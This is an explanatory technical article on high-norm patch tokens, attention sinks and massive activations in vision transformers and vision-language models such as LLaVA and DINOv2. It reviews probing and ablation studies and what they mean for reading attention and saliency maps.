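# High-norm tokens and the interpretation of vision-language models

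## How vision-language models turn patches into tokens, and how explanations read them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and produces text. Nearly all are transformers, which turn their input into a list of vectors, called tokens, and pass the list through a stack of layers. A text token stands for a word or part of a word. An image token starts out as a description of one small square of the image, called a patch, so it is known as a patch token.

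Each patch token corresponds to a region of the image, so researchers can try to explain a model's answer by scoring the tokens and overlaying the scores on the image. The resulting map appears to show which regions mattered. In many models, though, a few patch tokens have much longer vectors than the others, have lost much of the detail of their own patch, and receive a large share of the attention. Researchers call these high-norm tokens and disagree about what they do. Some may store information about the whole image, while others may only absorb unused attention.

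### One image on its way to an answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is a useful example because its parts are simple and much of the research uses it. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps. The software crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. An image encoder called CLIP turns the patches into vectors, a small connector network converts those vectors into inputs for the language model, and the language model writes the answer.

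The encoder is a vision transformer, a design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts an image H pixels high and W pixels wide into squares of P pixels a side, which gives N = HW/P² patches. LLaVA's encoder uses squares of 14 pixels a side, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels gives a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers. A learned matrix maps these numbers to a vector of fixed width (1,024 entries in an encoder of this size), and the encoder adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which marks the patch's place in the grid. The encoder also puts one extra token, called [CLS], at the front of the list. This token has no patch of its own, and its final vector represents the whole image. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their model to classify images,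 the classifier used only the [CLS] vector.

The encoder passes the patch vectors to the connector. In LLaVA, the connector converts each vector separately to the width that the language model expects, so 576 patch vectors become 576 image tokens. These tokens don't correspond to any words. The language model receives them before the tokens of the question and produces its answer one token at a time. The language model is by far the largest part of the system, with more than 95% of the parameters in the seven-billion-parameter version, according to Neo and colleagues.

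In the encoder, every token can take information from every other token, but in the language model a token can take information only from itself and the tokens before it. Because the image comes before the question, the vectors at the image positions are the same whatever the user asks. The question can only change how much the later text tokens take from each of these vectors.

Qwen3-VL, a newer family of open models from Alibaba, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and its connector compresses each block of 2 × 2 patch vectors into a single token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). An image of 896 by 896 pixels therefore has 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches but gives the language model only 784 tokens, as *VTCBench* (2025) lists. Each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so an odd vector from the encoder reaches the language model blended with three neighbours. Qwen3-VL also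 takes vectors from three different depths of the encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model. Information in a patch token halfway through the encoder can therefore reach the language model without passing through the encoder's last layer.

### Inside a layer

The encoder and the language model are built from the same kind of layer, which has two parts. An attention step lets tokens take information from one another. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron: two learned matrices with a simple non-linear function between them) works on each token alone. Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

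$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x'))$$

LN is layer normalisation, explained below. At any depth, a token's vector is its starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Attention is the only step that carries information from one token to another, so anything a patch token holds about a distant part of the image must have come through attention. Elhage and colleagues, who worked on text models, think that part of a token's vector is often set aside for information about other tokens.

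The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take two vectors with four entries each:

- (1, −2, 2, 4) has norm √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = √25 = 5.
- (1, −2, 2, 100) has norm √(1 + 4 + 4 + 10,000) ≈ 100.04.

The two vectors agree in three of their four entries, but the second has twenty times the norm. Because a single entry can produce a large norm, we can infer little from the norm about the size of the other entries. Real high-norm tokens often have extremely large values, known as massive activations, in a few fixed dimensions.

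Layer normalisation rescales each vector before attention or the MLP uses it. The original version subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposes a simpler variant that skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. In the example the root mean squares are 2.5 and about 50, so the vectors become (0.4, −0.8, 0.8, 1.6) and roughly (0.02, −0.04, 0.04, 2). Both now have norm 2, but the first three entries of the second vector are close to zero because its large fourth entry made the divisor so large.

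The network then multiplies every dimension by a learned weight. A weight of 0.01 on the fourth dimension would turn the second vector into (0.02, −0.04, 0.04, 0.02), and the small entries would count again. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found a similar effect in the largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. They used a variant with register tokens, which are extra tokens that have no patch. The longest register vector pointed in nearly the same direction from image to image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 (1 would mean the same direction). A few enormous dimensions caused the resemblance, but layer normalisation scaled them down before attention, and what remained could still differ between images. Comparing raw vectors is therefore a poor test of whether a long token is empty.

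### Attention, and why the weights add up to one

An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side, each with its own learned matrices. From every normalised token vector a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* determine how much *i* takes from *j*, and the value of *j* is what it takes. The head multiplies query and key entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of their length *d* to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

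$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all the tokens that *i* can attend to, so the weights of token *i* sum to one.

Suppose a head responds to faces and the image has none. If there are four tokens and each scores −10, a very poor match, each gets a weight of ¼. Each would also get ¼ if they all scored +10, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number. The weights therefore depend only on the differences between scores. No set of scores can give every token zero weight, so the head must attend to some tokens even when none match.

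A head can avoid this if one token has a key that matches almost any query and a value close to zero. If that token scores 8 while three others score 0, it gets 99.9% of the attention weight and the others get about 0.03% each. The head then adds almost nothing. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called tokens that collect unneeded attention in text models "attention sinks".

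Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, saw the pattern in a text model and in a small vision transformer, where the favoured tokens lay on uninformative patches such as background and had smaller values than the rest. Their hypothesis links the pattern to extreme activations. An attention weight of exactly zero would need an infinite gap between scores, so training keeps pushing to widen the gap. Layer normalisation shrinks large vectors before attention, so an earlier MLP has to output a very large number for any of it to remain after the rescaling. If they are right, some of the huge entries exist mainly to steer attention.

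*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need a sink for one artificial task, which is to output the average of the preceding tokens at one marked position and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this accurately enough must, with high probability, place nearly all its attention on the contentless first token at every unmarked position. For models with more layers, the proof guarantees this only for at least one layer and one position. If softmax is replaced with a function whose weights need not add up to one, a model can solve the task without a sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports a matching result for trained text models. The theorem shows that softmax can force a sink, but not that any particular patch token in a real model is one, since a token might draw attention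 because it holds something useful.

Some new designs also loosen the constraint. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5's language model use linear attention, which has no softmax, and that the remaining layers have a gate that can reduce the attention output. Ran-Milo notes that gated attention shows no sinks. Findings from LLaVA may not carry over to such models.

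### Weight is not contribution

An attention weight is a share. What actually enters the receiving token's vector is the weight times the sending token's value, after one more learned matrix has brought the value back to the full width. That product is the token's contribution:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here *W^V* and *b^V* produce the value, and *W^O* widens it. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a transformed value of norm 0.1 makes a contribution of norm 0.09. Another with a weight of only 0.1 but a transformed value of norm 5 makes a contribution of norm 0.5, more than five times as large. A picture of the weights would show the first token brightly and the second only faintly.

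In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the norm of the contribution and tried it on BERT, an early transformer for text. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on [SEP], a marker that separates passages, but the new measure showed that [SEP] contributed little. For that marker, weight and value norm had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to multiply smaller value vectors.

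*CAPA* (2026) found two clusters among the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL that earlier work had classed as sinks because of their massive activations. Some had high attention weights but contributed almost nothing, as in BERT, while others had large value vectors and contributed a great deal. Neither attention maps nor the massive activations distinguished the two clusters.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, makes low information part of the definition of a sink. That is harmless for text markers, but for image tokens it assumes an answer to the disputed question of how much information they carry. It seems safer to call a token a sink when it receives a large share of attention whatever the input or question, and then to test what it passes on. Even a large contribution doesn't prove that the token influences the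 answer, because contributions from different heads can cancel and later layers may not use them.

### Ways of explaining a model patch by patch

The oldest method is to draw the attention weights as a map. One picks a token (the [CLS] token in an encoder, or a word of the question or answer in a language model), takes its weights on the image tokens, usually averages them over the heads, and lays them out on the grid of patches. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew such maps for LLaVA-1.5 in *See What You Are Told*. The map for the word "bird" highlights the bird, but some unrelated patches are highlighted whichever word one picks.

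Gradient methods measure how much an output's score would change if a token's vector or a pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients, a popular version, adds up these gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Neo and colleagues asked whether the image contained a certain object, then computed integrated gradients for the word "Yes" in 50 steps. Relevance propagation, a related method, starts from the output score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until each patch has a share. A saliency map is any picture that scores image regions by their supposed importance, whichever method produced it.

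Occlusion is more direct. One hides part of the input, reruns the model and compares the answers. Occlusion has two easily confused versions. Painting noise over a dog's pixels removes the dog before any token can encode it. Replacing the dog's patch tokens after the encoder has finished removes only the information in those tokens, so any information about the dog that attention has already copied to other tokens remains. Neo and colleagues used both versions and, for the second, replaced tokens with an average image-token vector.

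The logit lens multiplies a vector from the middle of the language model by the matrix that normally produces the output words, then picks the word that scores highest. Applying it at every image position gives a word for each patch. In a photograph of a sweater with a diamond pattern, Neo and colleagues got "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", at the patches showing the diamonds.

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train on a network's token vectors while keeping the network fixed. If a probe can predict a patch's position in the grid, for example, the vectors contain that information in a form that is easy to extract, but the network may not use it.

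Sparse autoencoders rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Beyond Semantics* uses them on CLIP to separate features of the whole image from features of a single place. The features come without names, and a common way to name one is to look at the patches where it is strongest. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) had another vision-language model, Gemma 3, caption those patches.

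### The assumption underneath

To interpret most of these results in terms of the image, we have to match each token to a location. Researchers usually assume that the token at a position describes the patch at that position. Methods that hide or slightly change the pixels themselves don't need this assumption, because the location of those pixels in the input is known. Lappe and Giese describe a related "patch integration assumption", which holds that the vector for the whole image is an average of local patch features weighted by the attention of [CLS].

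The architecture doesn't guarantee that a patch token's final vector still describes its patch, though this is reasonable to expect. Each token starts as its own patch and position, and layers add to that start instead of replacing it. The diamonds on the sweater also came out in the right place. But attention can add information from anywhere in the image, and a later layer can erase what was there by adding its negative. Training doesn't necessarily preserve local detail either. When the classifier uses only [CLS], as in the original vision transformer, the loss doesn't directly penalize the model if the final vector at the top left has nothing to do with that part of the image.

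It is easy to make this assumption without noticing when naming features. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* concludes from its captions that high-norm tokens carry texture and background structure. This may be right, but such tokens tend to sit on plain background, so a captioner that sees the patch will describe plain background regardless of what the vector encodes.

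The assumption is least safe for high-norm tokens, because they hold less about their own patch than other tokens do and, in the first encoders probed for this, more about the whole image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that only 2.37% of patch tokens in DINOv2 had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. But a few tokens can take up much of an attention map. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested ten current vision-language models. In seven of them, sinks outside the object in question took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image at the layer where the effect was strongest, though not all of these sinks have a high norm. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that reads chest X-rays relies on the lung or on a hospital's label in the corner,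 and the attention map lights up in the corner. The model may be using the label, or the token there may store a summary of the whole X-ray, including the lung, or it may hold nothing useful and merely attract attention. The map looks the same in all three cases, but the auditor should report that the model relies on the label only in the first.

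## What probes find inside high-norm image tokens

To test whether a high-norm token holds a summary of the image, researchers can train a linear probe on its vector and see what the probe can predict. Most who have tried this studied image encoders without a language model attached, mainly DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels. LLaVA and many other vision-language models instead use CLIP, which behaves somewhat differently from DINOv2.

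### Where and when high-norm tokens appear

Darcet and colleagues started from the finding that LOST, an algorithm that finds objects in unlabelled photographs by comparing patch vectors, works well with DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2. Yet DINOv2 does well on other tasks that need detail about each patch, such as estimating depth. They saw bright spots in the background of DINOv2's attention maps but not in DINO's. The tokens at those spots had about ten times the norm of the others.

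In DINOv2-g, the largest version, a histogram of the token norms has two peaks. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff of 150 by hand to separate them, and 2.37% of tokens fall above it. They noted that other models might need a different cutoff.

The high-norm tokens separate from the others around layer 15 of the model's 40, and they appear only after the first third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. The training method also seems to matter, since masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches, had no such tokens. Darcet and colleagues suspect this is because masked training scores each patch separately and never requires a summary of the whole image.

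Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours at the start of the network, before attention had mixed information between patches. High-norm tokens later formed on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, usually plain background. They were also more common near the border, where photographers tend to leave background. The researchers think the model reuses tokens whose patches add little, storing information about the whole image in them.

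Where outliers appear can depend on the training code as well as the image. In Meta's released DINOv2, the positions where outliers appeared most often formed vertical stripes. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to training code that shrank the grid of position embeddings from 16 × 16 to 7 × 7 without smoothing, and the stripes disappeared once they added smoothing. The resizing therefore explains the location of some bright spots in DINOv2 attention maps.

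In CLIP, the same patch can also carry an outlier token in one crop of an image and an ordinary token in another, even when its pixels are identical. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, cut two overlapping crops from each of 1,000 images, one patch apart in each direction, so that the shared patches had identical pixels. They measured how far the attention of [CLS] would have to move to turn one crop's map into the other's. In CLIP-L/14, the distance was 4.4 patch widths for attention on outlier tokens and 1.3 for attention on the others. Attention on a handful of tokens tends to score worse on this measure than attention spread over hundreds, so comparing the two distances is a little unfair.

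### What the probes recovered

Darcet and colleagues tested for local information in two ways. A linear model that predicted each token's position in the grid was right for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of high-norm ones. Its guesses were off by an average of 0.79 grid steps for normal tokens and 5.09 for high-norm ones. Another linear model reconstructed the pixels of each token's patch, with an error of 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm ones. The plain patches where high-norm tokens tend to appear should be the easiest to reconstruct, so the patches themselves probably don't explain the higher error.

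The probes' weaker results on outlier tokens may be partly due to how they were trained. Darcet and colleagues trained one position model and one pixel model on all the tokens, then scored outlier and normal tokens separately. If only about one token in forty is an outlier, the models will mostly fit the normal tokens. A probe trained only on outliers might recover more information from them.

To test for global information, they picked one token at random from each image, either normal or high-norm, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. They did this on 14 datasets; the table shows six of them, with [CLS] accuracy for reference.

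| Dataset | Normal token | High-norm token | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Cars | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 37.7% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| Scenes (Places205) | 53.1% | 55.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

A linear classifier can name the type of aircraft in an image about four times in five from a single high-norm token, even though that token often sits on a patch of empty background. Accuracy hardly depended on which token of a given kind was chosen, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point for both high-norm and ordinary tokens.

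The gap is much smaller on ImageNet, where high-norm tokens beat normal ones by only 3.2 points. A single normal token already gives 65.8% accuracy across a thousand classes, so a classifier can clearly extract a good deal from it about the rest of the image.

The gap may be so small on ImageNet and Places205 because they have by far the most training images of the 14 datasets. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the ImageNet test on DINOv2-g with 200,000 of the 1.2 million images. High-norm tokens gave 68.3%, about the same as before, but normal tokens fell to 50.0%. Perhaps both kinds of token contain the class and it is easier to read from high-norm tokens, so a probe on normal tokens needs more examples to nearly catch up. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this is a guess.

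When a linear probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that the probe can't use or couldn't learn from the examples it had. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) used a linear probe to predict coarse properties of an image, such as average colour, from all its patch vectors. Adding four register tokens raised the share of the variation in colour that the probe could explain from 57.3% to 66.3%. This doesn't mean the colour was missing from the patches, because, as they note, the result concerns what this probe can access, and the patches may hold more in total.

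A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to change or remove the token and see how the output changes.

### Repeating the probes on other encoders

Baxevanakis and colleagues also ran the probes on three smaller encoders: OpenCLIP-B, an open counterpart of CLIP trained on images with captions; DeiT3-M, trained on labelled images; and DINOv2-S, the small version of DINOv2. They selected the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model instead of using a fixed cutoff. Each cell below gives the figure for normal tokens, then the figure for the top 2%.

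| Encoder | Position accuracy | Average distance from true position | Image class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.48% / 7.60% | 0.67 / 7.41 | 50.04% / 68.33% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76% / 8.19% | 3.87 / 6.38 | 59.22% / 69.48% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.53% / 7.05% | 4.29 / 3.88 | 69.18% / 78.96% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05% / 19.18% | 1.07 / 1.27 | 55.61% / 57.00% |

The finding that high-norm tokens carry global information held up well. In the three encoders that have outliers, probes were 10 to 18 points more accurate at predicting the image's class from the highest-norm tokens than from normal ones. In DINOv2-S, where Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no outliers, there was almost no difference.

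The finding about local information is less certain. The longest tokens were worse for reconstructing pixels in all four encoders, but the position results are mixed outside the DINOv2 family. In OpenCLIP-B, probes recovered the exact position slightly more often from the longest tokens than from normal ones, but the average error for the longest tokens was 6.38 grid steps, compared with 5.35 for always guessing the centre of the image. The reverse was true in DeiT3-M, with slightly fewer exact hits and a smaller average error. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that the outliers do worse across tasks in the smaller models too, but their position figures don't really support this.

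Outliers in those two encoders had little position information to lose, since even normal tokens gave the right position less than 8% of the time. Baxevanakis and colleagues point out that DINOv2's training includes a task in which the model predicts the content of hidden patches, which encourages tokens to keep local detail. The difference in position information between normal tokens and outliers may therefore be largely specific to DINOv2. For vision-language models built on CLIP, the OpenCLIP row is probably the better guide.

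The claim that outliers need a large model is also specific to DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, and OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. Bach et al. (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, also report high-norm tokens in smaller models.

The results differ more in encoders that merge patches, so that later layers have fewer and larger ones. In one of these, PVT-b2, probes identified the image's class less accurately from the highest-norm tokens than from normal tokens (63.5% against 69.3%), and the position probe was right for all of the highest-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to the design's convolutions, which preserve the layout of the image. However, PVT's final grid has only 49 positions, so the top 2% of tokens by norm is about one token per image. If that token is always in the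 same place, the position probe can easily get a perfect score. Either way, a high norm alone doesn't show that a token stores a summary of the image.

A patch token can resemble the summary token, [CLS], without having a high norm. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) took ImageNet pictures with a single labelled object and found the patch token most similar to [CLS]. That token lay inside the box around the object for only 42.7% of images in a standard vision transformer, and for 45.3% in the original DINO, which has no high-norm tokens. For a ResNet, an older kind of network without attention, they compared the patches with their average instead, and the figure was 68.4%. They found this bias towards the background from the start of training, whereas Darcet and colleagues saw high norms only after a third of the way through. Information about the object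 seems to spread into the background quite generally, and the high-norm tokens may just be the most visible part of this.

### Do the tokens depend on the image at all?

In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) studied the same DINOv2-g and concluded that high-norm tokens contain almost no information about the input, whether local or global, which is nearly the opposite of what Darcet and colleagues concluded. In 500 ImageNet photographs, the high-norm tokens had an average norm of 434.0, against 57.6 for the rest. Within an image they pointed in almost the same direction, 3.1 degrees apart on average, while the average angle between all the patch tokens was 72.8 degrees. The direction also varied little between images. When Wang and colleagues averaged the high-norm tokens of each image, the averages from different images were just 5.5 degrees apart.

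They could even predict the direction without showing the model a picture. Imagine that there is only one token, and replace the non-linear parts of each layer with linear approximations. Layer *i* then multiplies the token's vector by a fixed matrix *E*ᵢ (and adds a constant, which we can ignore here), so the layers up to *i* together multiply it by

$$G_i = E_i E_{i-1} \cdots E_0$$

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix usually turns it towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, whatever direction it started in, and makes it grow without limit if the stretching factor is above one. The same idea applies here, although the matrices differ from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues calculated the leading left singular vector of *G*ᵢ, which is the direction of its longest output. After layer 20, this direction was very close to that of the real high-norm tokens.

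This explains why the tokens look so alike, but they must contain some information about the image. If they were the same for every image, Darcet and colleagues' classifier would give every aircraft the same label and be right about 1% of the time instead of 79.1%.

High-norm tokens from two images can point in nearly the same direction and still differ enough to encode the type of an aircraft. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 2 × 434 × sin(2.75°), or about 42. A normal token has a length of about 58, so this difference is nearly three-quarters as long as a normal token.

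Lappe and Giese explain the disagreement in much the same way. The similarity of 0.9989 they measured between images corresponds to an angle of about 2.7 degrees and comes from a few dimensions with enormous values. A linear probe can give those dimensions a weight near zero and read the rest, and so can the matrices that compute keys and values. Wang and colleagues measured similarity, which misses the small differences that Darcet and colleagues' linear probes can detect.

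However, Lappe and Giese measured a register token in a version of DINOv2 whose patch tokens no longer have high norms. Their result applies to high-norm patch tokens only if registers took over those tokens' function. They also showed only that the rest of the vector *could* differ between images in a useful way, while the classification probes show that it does.

A high-norm token in DINOv2-g is therefore probably best understood as the sum of two components. One is huge, nearly the same for every image, and comes from the weights. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) fits with this, since it links the outliers to fewer than ten neurons in a single layer. The other component is smaller and varies with the image. Some of it may come straight from [CLS], because Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*,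 found that in DINOv2-L these patches attend strongly to [CLS] at layers 13 to 15, just before their norms rise sharply. If so, the same token could attract attention with one component and store information in the other, and we couldn't sort such tokens neatly into stores and sinks.

### What other tokens can take from them

A probe reads the token's whole vector, but other tokens receive only its value. Baxevanakis and colleagues mapped the lengths of queries, keys and values in the last layer of several encoders. In DINOv2-L, certain tokens had unusually long keys and unusually short values, as one would expect of a sink. DINOv2-S also had such tokens, but most of them looked ordinary in the final output, so a token can have the keys and values typical of a sink without having a high norm.

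In OpenCLIP-B, the tokens with high output norms also had short values, though their keys were short too. Darcet and colleagues had similarly found that the outliers in OpenCLIP showed up clearly when they compared patches by their keys or queries and disappeared when they used values. They suggested that the matrix that computes the values cancels whatever makes these tokens stand out.

This is weak evidence against the idea that high-norm tokens mainly store information, at least for OpenCLIP. The maps cover only a few example images, and DeiT3-M fitted neither pattern. A value vector with a small norm can still matter if its attention weight is large enough. In a vision-language model like LLaVA, the connector receives the token's whole vector, not its value vector, so information that [CLS] can't get from the token may still reach the language model.

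### Texture, and the trouble with "the longest 2%"

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma and colleagues propose a different role for high-norm tokens, that of a "texture sink". Their evidence includes the captions discussed earlier, which described background and texture for the sparse-autoencoder features of high-norm patch tokens, but objects and other high-level content for the features of register tokens. A second labelling method based on CLIP gave similar results.

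The way they chose the tokens is a problem. They took the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms at layer 8 of DINOv2-small, copying the percentage that Darcet and colleagues had measured at the output of DINOv2-g. But neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues saw outliers in the small model. Taking a fixed percentage always selects some tokens, and in a model without outliers these are just the ordinary tokens with the highest norms.

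Baxevanakis and colleagues found that in DINOv2-S, the 2% of output tokens with the highest norms were at patches *less* like their neighbours than usual, the reverse of the pattern in DINOv2-g. If the same is true at layer 8, Varma and colleagues may have collected ordinary tokens from highly textured patches, and the captions then described that texture. The CLIP check can't rule this out because it tests the labels, not the choice of tokens.

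Varma and colleagues also tested how much the features matter by setting the five most active to zero, rebuilding the vectors and measuring how much the model's representation changed. Its similarity to the original fell by 48.17% for register features and by only 0.31% for features from the long patch tokens. However, zeroing the five *least* active register features did almost as much damage, 47.05%. Varma and colleagues attribute this to a general breakdown when more than one register is disturbed. It may instead be because the two sets of features overlap. According to the paper's figures, the autoencoders allow only six active features per token, and if there are six, the top five and the bottom five have four in common. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence of what individual features do. The 0.31% effect for the long patch tokens is about what one would expect from a few ordinary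 tokens.

A fixed cutoff doesn't transfer well between models, because the scale of their norms differs so much. In DeiT3-S, most norms lie between 200 and 900, so a cutoff of 150 would mark nearly every token as an outlier. Ro and colleagues used a cutoff of 60 for one version of CLIP and 100 for two others. DeiT3-S also has no second peak, only a long tail up to about 1,400, and it isn't obvious that any cutoff would separate two kinds of token. It seems best to plot the norms first, and to speak of outliers only if the plot shows a gap where the cutoff can go.

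The layer at which norms are measured also matters. Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens in DINOv2-L that received a great deal of attention from [CLS] but had unremarkable norms in the output, and they concluded that high attention and high norm are separate. But attention in the last layer uses the vectors produced by the previous layer. Ma and colleagues measured those vectors and found that the background tokens that drew the most attention had an average norm of 523, against about 55 for the others. The last layer then shrank the high-norm tokens. So in this model the tokens probably had high norms when [CLS] attended to them, and measuring at the output missed this.

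The idea that high-norm tokens carry some information about the background has better support in CLIP, where the outliers are real. Ro and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three versions of CLIP. They classed a feature as local if it stayed on the same content when the crop shifted by a patch, and as global if it moved around. In CLIP-L/14, the global features were far stronger on outlier tokens than on other tokens (171.6 against 2.7), while the local features were weaker (25.4 against 52.4). As evidence for global storage, this is partly circular, because outliers themselves move when the crop shifts, so a feature that only marked a token as an outlier would count as global.

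The version that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels was an exception, because its stable features were also stronger on outliers than on other tokens (89.3 against 50.9). Ro and colleagues think this model's outliers share features with the plain background around them. LLaVA-1.5, the most-studied vision-language model, uses this encoder, so its high-norm tokens may well carry some information about their surroundings.

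## What large activations do in language models

Language models also have a few tokens with very long vectors that receive much of the attention. The most prominent is the first token, which can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever text follows. It therefore can't contain a summary of that text, and the attention it receives must have another cause. This counts against the idea that transformers generally use such tokens to store information about the whole input.

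### The first token as a sink

Xiao and colleagues came across the effect while trying to save memory. A language model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and in a long conversation it eventually has to drop some. They tried dropping the oldest, running Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and keeping only the latest 1,024. The model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, was 5,158 (lower is better). When they kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40.

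In the language model Xiao and colleagues tested, attention heads beyond the first two layers attend heavily to the first token, even though it carries little information about text much later in the sequence. Dropping that token removes most of the softmax denominator, so the weights on the remaining tokens rise sharply. The token's position apparently matters rather than its content, because perplexity was still only 5.60 when they replaced the first four tokens with newline characters. They think training settles on the first token because every later token can attend to it.

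Attention sinks can form even in text that makes no sense. Gu, Pang and colleagues, in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this test on ordinary text and 91% did on randomly chosen tokens. When the input was a single repeated token, no heads did, because all the vectors were identical and the attention spread among them.

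### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the vectors of high-norm tokens in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, each token's vector has 4,096 entries. For one short sentence, a layer's output had about 40,000 entries with a median size of 0.2, and the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. They call an entry a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

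In this model, massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or newline. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. The dimensions and tokens differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token has massive activations, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur on words such as "and" and "of". Training produces them. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) followed nine sizes of the Pythia model through training and found no massive activations at the start.

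The values of the largest activations depend very little on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, about 5.5% of the mean. The median activation magnitude averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the model's performance depends on the exact values of the massive activations or only on their average. If a massive activation carries information about the text, replacing it with its average over many texts should hurt performance. If it works as a constant, using the average should do no harm, but setting it to zero might. They made each change once, in the layer where the massive activations first appear. Accuracy in the table is the mean over five sets of questions.

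| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity (WikiText) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting four large activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero destroys the model's performance, but setting them to their average values changes essentially nothing. Zeroing four ordinary activations also has no effect.

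*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 17 models that have massive activations. Replacing the activations with their average was practically harmless in all of them. Setting them to zero raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 7.26 to 18,441, but that of Falcon-2-11B only from 4.91 to 5.28 and that of Phi-4 from 6.08 to 6.23. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be badly affected. The values therefore seem to be constants in all 17 models, but not every model depends on them.

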